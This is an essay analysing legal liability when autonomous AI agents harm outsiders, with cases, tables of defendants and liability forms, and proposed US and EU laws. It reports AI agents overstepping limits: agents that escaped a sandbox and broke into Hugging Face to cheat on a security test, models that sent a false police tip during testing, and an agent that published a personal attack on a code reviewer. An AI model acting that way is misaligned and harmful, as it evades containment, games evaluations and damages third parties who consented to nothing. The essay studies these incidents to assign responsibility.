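Outsiders can't easily tell how independently the agent acted. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents, contained many posts by humans pretending to be AI. The agent's independence matters for a legal claim because an operator who asked for the attack would be in much the same position as someone who wrote it.

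### A break-in and a false police tip

Two later incidents happened while AI companies were testing their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Sina's *当AI失控，谁来担责？* (2026), a Chinese version of an MIT Technology Review article.

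Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by telling AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm.

Neither Hugging Face nor the police had agreed to take part in a test. They could at least learn who was responsible, because the companies came forward. Three publicised incidents can't show how often agents harm outsiders, especially since victims may not realise that an agent was involved.

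### Finding the operator

A victim who wants compensation has to find out who ran the agent, choose a defendant, prove the claim and collect the money. Shambaugh would have had trouble with even the first step, because the operator confessed anonymously.

In the United States, he could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub to disclose the account's details. Courts usually require some evidence that a claim has merit before they identify an anonymous speaker. GitHub's records might contain only an e-mail address created for the agent and the IP address of a rented server, and he would need another court order to trace each one.

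The model companies might have records of the agent's conversations, but each would have only part of the record, and Shambaugh wouldn't know which companies to ask. A token with an "act" field could identify the agent to GitHub, but Shambaugh would never see the token, and a name like "booking-agent-07" doesn't identify a person.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that this problem is new. The law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Rajagopalan therefore thinks legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. This seems right for victims, since a judgment against an agent with no money would be worthless to them.

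### Choosing a defendant

Even with every name, Shambaugh would have to decide which party to sue:

| Possible defendant | Reason to sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, who was also the user | Set up the agent and left it running | May have little money |
| The agent provider | Supplied the software that let the agent act | OpenClaw is self-hosted, so no company ran this agent |
| The model developer | Trained the model that wrote the post | The agent used several models |
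| The website that hosted the post | Made the attack public | Federal law protects websites from most claims over their users' posts |

Ben's most attractive defendant is Ana's agent provider, which is easy to identify, has more money than Ana, and chose the model. Its terms may make Ana responsible for what the agent does, but Ben never accepted them. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which explains that contracts between vendors and the businesses using their software don't bind consumers or regulators.

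A vendor can be liable alongside its customer. Job applicants sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, for discrimination. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Like Ben, the applicants had not chosen the software.

### Proving the claim

In the United States, the usual claim for a damaged reputation is defamation. Shambaugh would have to show that someone published a false statement of fact about him, with the required degree of fault, and that it harmed him. "Gatekeeping" and "prejudice" sound more like opinions than facts, so his claim might fail even if the operator admitted everything. Ben's claim is stronger because "steals from guests" is a factual statement that a court can find true or false.

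The degree of fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure in the debate about AI-written code, he would have to prove actual malice by an operator who may not have read the post before it appeared.

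Causation is fairly easy to prove against the operator, who gave the agent a way to publish without review. It is harder to prove against a model developer. If the agent divided its work equally among three models and no log survived, the chance that any one of them wrote the post would be about one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard.

### Four forms of liability

If the post had contained a clearly false statement of fact, Shambaugh's prospects would still depend on the form of liability:

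| Form of liability | What Shambaugh would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator failed to take reasonable care, for example by letting the agent publish without review | His best claim under present law |
| Employer-style liability | The post would be a wrong if an employee had written it while doing assigned work | He could win even if the operator was careful, if a court applied the rule to software |
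| Strict liability | The agent caused a type of harm that the rule covers | He would need a new law that covers reputations |
| Product liability | The model or the agent software was defective | Weak, because this law mainly covers injuries and damaged property |

A **negligence** rule rewards operators who take precautions. For example, an operator who required approval for any post naming a real person would have a good defence. But the victim has to show what the operator did wrong, and the operator holds most of the records. If the operator and the developer were both careful and the agent still caused harm, the victim bears the loss.

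**Employer-style liability** would treat an agent's operator like an employer, who must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer trained and supervised them well. The victim would not have to investigate the operator's precautions. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent's work. The operator could argue that the agent's job was to improve software and that attacking a reviewer had nothing to do with it. But it seems fairer to include publishing in the agent's work, because the operator chose to let it publish.

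The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues for strict liability by comparing agents with farm animals, whose owners commonly have to pay for damage regardless of intent. Whoever deployed an agent would be liable, even if the model was open source. This rule would be simple for victims, but a hobbyist who took every reasonable precaution could still owe a ruinous sum.

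A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, would instead impose strict liability on the developers of the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. However, the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help Shambaugh or Ben.

**Product liability.** American courts usually judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test similar to the one for negligence. A second Future of Life Institute bill would classify advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider its human controls, its security and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would also apply product liability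 to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, injured people could sue over defective design or a failure to warn, among other grounds.

These rules would not help Hugging Face much, because product liability normally concerns products that someone has sold or distributed, and OpenAI's agents caused the damage during a test. A negligence claim fits better. Hugging Face could ask how the agents got out of the sandbox and why nobody stopped them sooner, though courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

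Strict liability is easiest to justify for hacking tests like OpenAI's, because the developer chooses whether to run the test and how to contain it, while an outside company doesn't know that it needs protection. For an ordinary user whose agent writes one bad review, a negligence standard seems fairer, provided the victim can obtain the agent's records.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

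Many laws depend on what a person intended or knew, and a program may have no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that this could let people escape liability by using software. They propose that the law either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and hold the people behind the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

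The responsible party is always a person or company. In their account, liability can arise in three ways:

- Someone uses an agent to act on their behalf, much as a principal uses a human agent.
- Someone designs, trains or supervises a program carelessly.
- Someone hosts a program for others to use, although a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm.

Their general principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. If a company's human advisers must put clients first, its software must meet the same standard.

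Ayres and Balkin apply this to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They think the model should be treated like a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model doesn't investigate sources. Its designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for problems and keep the system up to date. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse poor design. Users would have to take reasonable steps to check the output before publishing it.

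In Shambaugh's case, this would shift the question from what the agent knew to what people did. A court can investigate whether the developer tested whether the model would write attacks on named people, and whether the operator had a way to review posts.

One objection is that an objective standard could discourage lawful speech. The Supreme Court has required proof of a speaker's state of mind in some cases because people may stay silent if an honest mistake can make them liable. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But its developer can be, and a company that faced negligence claims over every public figure might make its model refuse to discuss accurate reports of corruption.

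Ayres and Balkin also consider an objection based on the public's right to receive information, and reply that a speaker who acts with actual malice is liable even if people want to listen. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the actual malice rule also protects honest mistakes about public figures, and a negligence rule would protect fewer of them. Their proposal therefore seems stronger for private people such as Ben than for politicians.

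Another objection is that agents have changed since 2024. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, after considering several factors, without making the agent a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate an agent's legal status from the question of who must answer for its conduct.

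This could matter for the break-in at Hugging Face, since the main US hacking law requires intent. The agents may have pursued the break-in deliberately, in some sense, although nobody at OpenAI asked them to. The two proposals may often give the same result, because Ayres and Balkin would already presume that a program intends what it foreseeably does. The difficult step in both is attributing that intention to a company.

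### Kolt's analysis through agency law

Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory behind it mainly to explain why AI agents are hard to control. A user often knows less than the agent about what it is doing, has to leave some decisions to it and can't be sure it serves the user's interests. People manage the same problems with human agents by offering rewards, watching their work and punishing misconduct. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter software, and Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly for software that acts very quickly and makes decisions nobody can easily interpret.

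Kolt proposes three principles for governing agents. Inclusivity means that an agent's design should take account of people other than its user. Visibility means that others can find out where agents are operating and what they do. Liability means assigning the cost of harm to the people and companies that create or use agents.

Inclusivity matters most to third parties, because an agent's perfect loyalty to Ana may make it more dangerous to Ben. If falsely accusing Ben is the quickest way to get her a refund, loyalty gives the agent no reason to avoid it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent should refuse to post the accusation, but it could still join 199 others in overwhelming a volunteer with lawful requests.

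The main objection to using agency law here is that it deals mostly with the relationship between a principal and an agent, and with the contracts the agent makes. Agency law also assumes a clear principal, but Ana, her agent provider and the model's developer each control part of the agent's behaviour, and each could blame another. Kolt's analysis explains why agents cause harm better than it determines who should compensate Ben, so courts still need a rule such as negligence or strict liability.

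### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and California's AB 316

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in February 2024 that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

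The decision is an early sign that a company can't blame its own software, but it only weakly supports a claim by someone like Ben. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the airline's information, and that relationship created the airline's duty to him. Ben has no relationship with Ana or her agent provider.

California has a similar principle in statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". If Ben sued in California, neither Ana nor her agent provider could argue in defence that the agent acted on its own.

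AB 316 only removes one defence, so Ben would still have to prove every part of his claim. Defendants may dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company. A careful operator could therefore admit that the agent wrote the post and still win by showing that reasonable precautions would not have prevented it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

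The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A major update after that date can bring an older product under the new rules. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim without having bought or used it, and without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

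The directive also addresses the claimant's lack of evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals:

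| Harm caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A wrong instruction to a medical device injures a patient | Yes |
| The agent permanently deletes a stranger's family photographs | Yes |
| A false review damages Ben's reputation | Not by itself |
| A false review causes Ben a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | No, because only individuals can claim |

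The directive is a considerable improvement for people who suffer physical harm or lose personal data, but it would have done little for the known victims of the 2026 incidents. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude many self-hosted agents.

Each country's law on fault still governs other claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that this summer's incidents have renewed calls for legislation, including on harm during tests before a product goes on sale. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, also discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal.

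### The SAFE AI Act and other American proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to the law.

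Weil's warning weakens the administration's position, because the threat of a lawsuit can't improve behaviour that no existing claim covers. Several members of Congress have proposed new forms of liability:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced models | Unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm, even if they took reasonable care |
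| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking, including where a developer fails to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to offering a remedy to people who authorised nothing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls its liability rules ambitious. Under such rules, OpenAI would no longer have a good defence in arguing that no human intended to break into Hugging Face.

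The rule would be less useful to Shambaugh, because it targets the developer, not the person who left the agent running. Shambaugh would still have to find out which model wrote the post. The developer might also argue that the model's action was intended, because the operator had asked for an aggressive response.

The text is only a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so a state could add rules for operators.

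Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, also a draft, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking but would add both criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

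### Identifiers and insurance

A good claim is of little use if the victim can't find the defendant or the defendant can't pay. Agent identifiers could help victims find the defendant. For example, a website could require every agent that publishes posts to present a credential linked to a registered operator. The public would see only a code, like a car's number plate, and a court could order the registrar to reveal the operator's name.

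Tokens could then help third parties, because the website could refuse any agent without a valid identifier and store the identifier with each post. Ben could quote it in his complaint without needing to know which model or agent provider was involved. The registrar would have to verify the operator's identity, since a false name would defeat the purpose.

A leaked register of agents could expose people who have good reasons to publish anonymously. An operator can also avoid registration by presenting the agent as a human, as agents in ordinary browsers already do. Requiring registration only for agents that publish, send messages or make purchases on a large scale would protect many potential victims without covering every experiment on a home computer.

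Insurance can compensate victims when the defendant lacks the money. If one agent in 10,000 causes a $20,000 loss each year, the expected annual cost is $2 per agent, so insurance could be cheap even though few hobbyists could pay $20,000 themselves. A law could require insurance for agents that act in public, as many countries do for cars, and a website could check for it along with the identifier.

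Agents are harder to insure than cars because many of them run on the same model. An insurer that charged $2 a year for each of a million agents would collect $2 million. A faulty update that led one agent in 1,000 to cause a $20,000 loss would cost $20 million, or ten years of premiums, perhaps in a single day. Insurers would probably limit their total payments or exclude such events, and large developers would have to cover the rest.

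If everyone pays the same premium, an operator gains nothing by reviewing posts before publication. Insurers could encourage care by charging less for agents with spending limits, reliable logs and a working stop button, but they would have to check that operators kept using these safeguards. Ordinary policies often exclude deliberate harm, so a compulsory scheme should pay the victim first and then recover the money from an operator who ordered the attack. The scheme would also need a fund for victims of uninsured or untraceable agents.

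Contract terms can still make it harder for victims to get paid. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would ban forced arbitration and void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The bill covers only catastrophes, so Ben would need similar terms in an ordinary liability law.

Ben probably needs the review removed most urgently, because guests can already read the accusation and compensation may take years. A travel site that accepts posts from agents could give people named in those posts a quick way to challenge them, and suspend the agent's posting rights while it investigates. This would give Ben some control over an agent he never authorised, without requiring him to identify its operator first.
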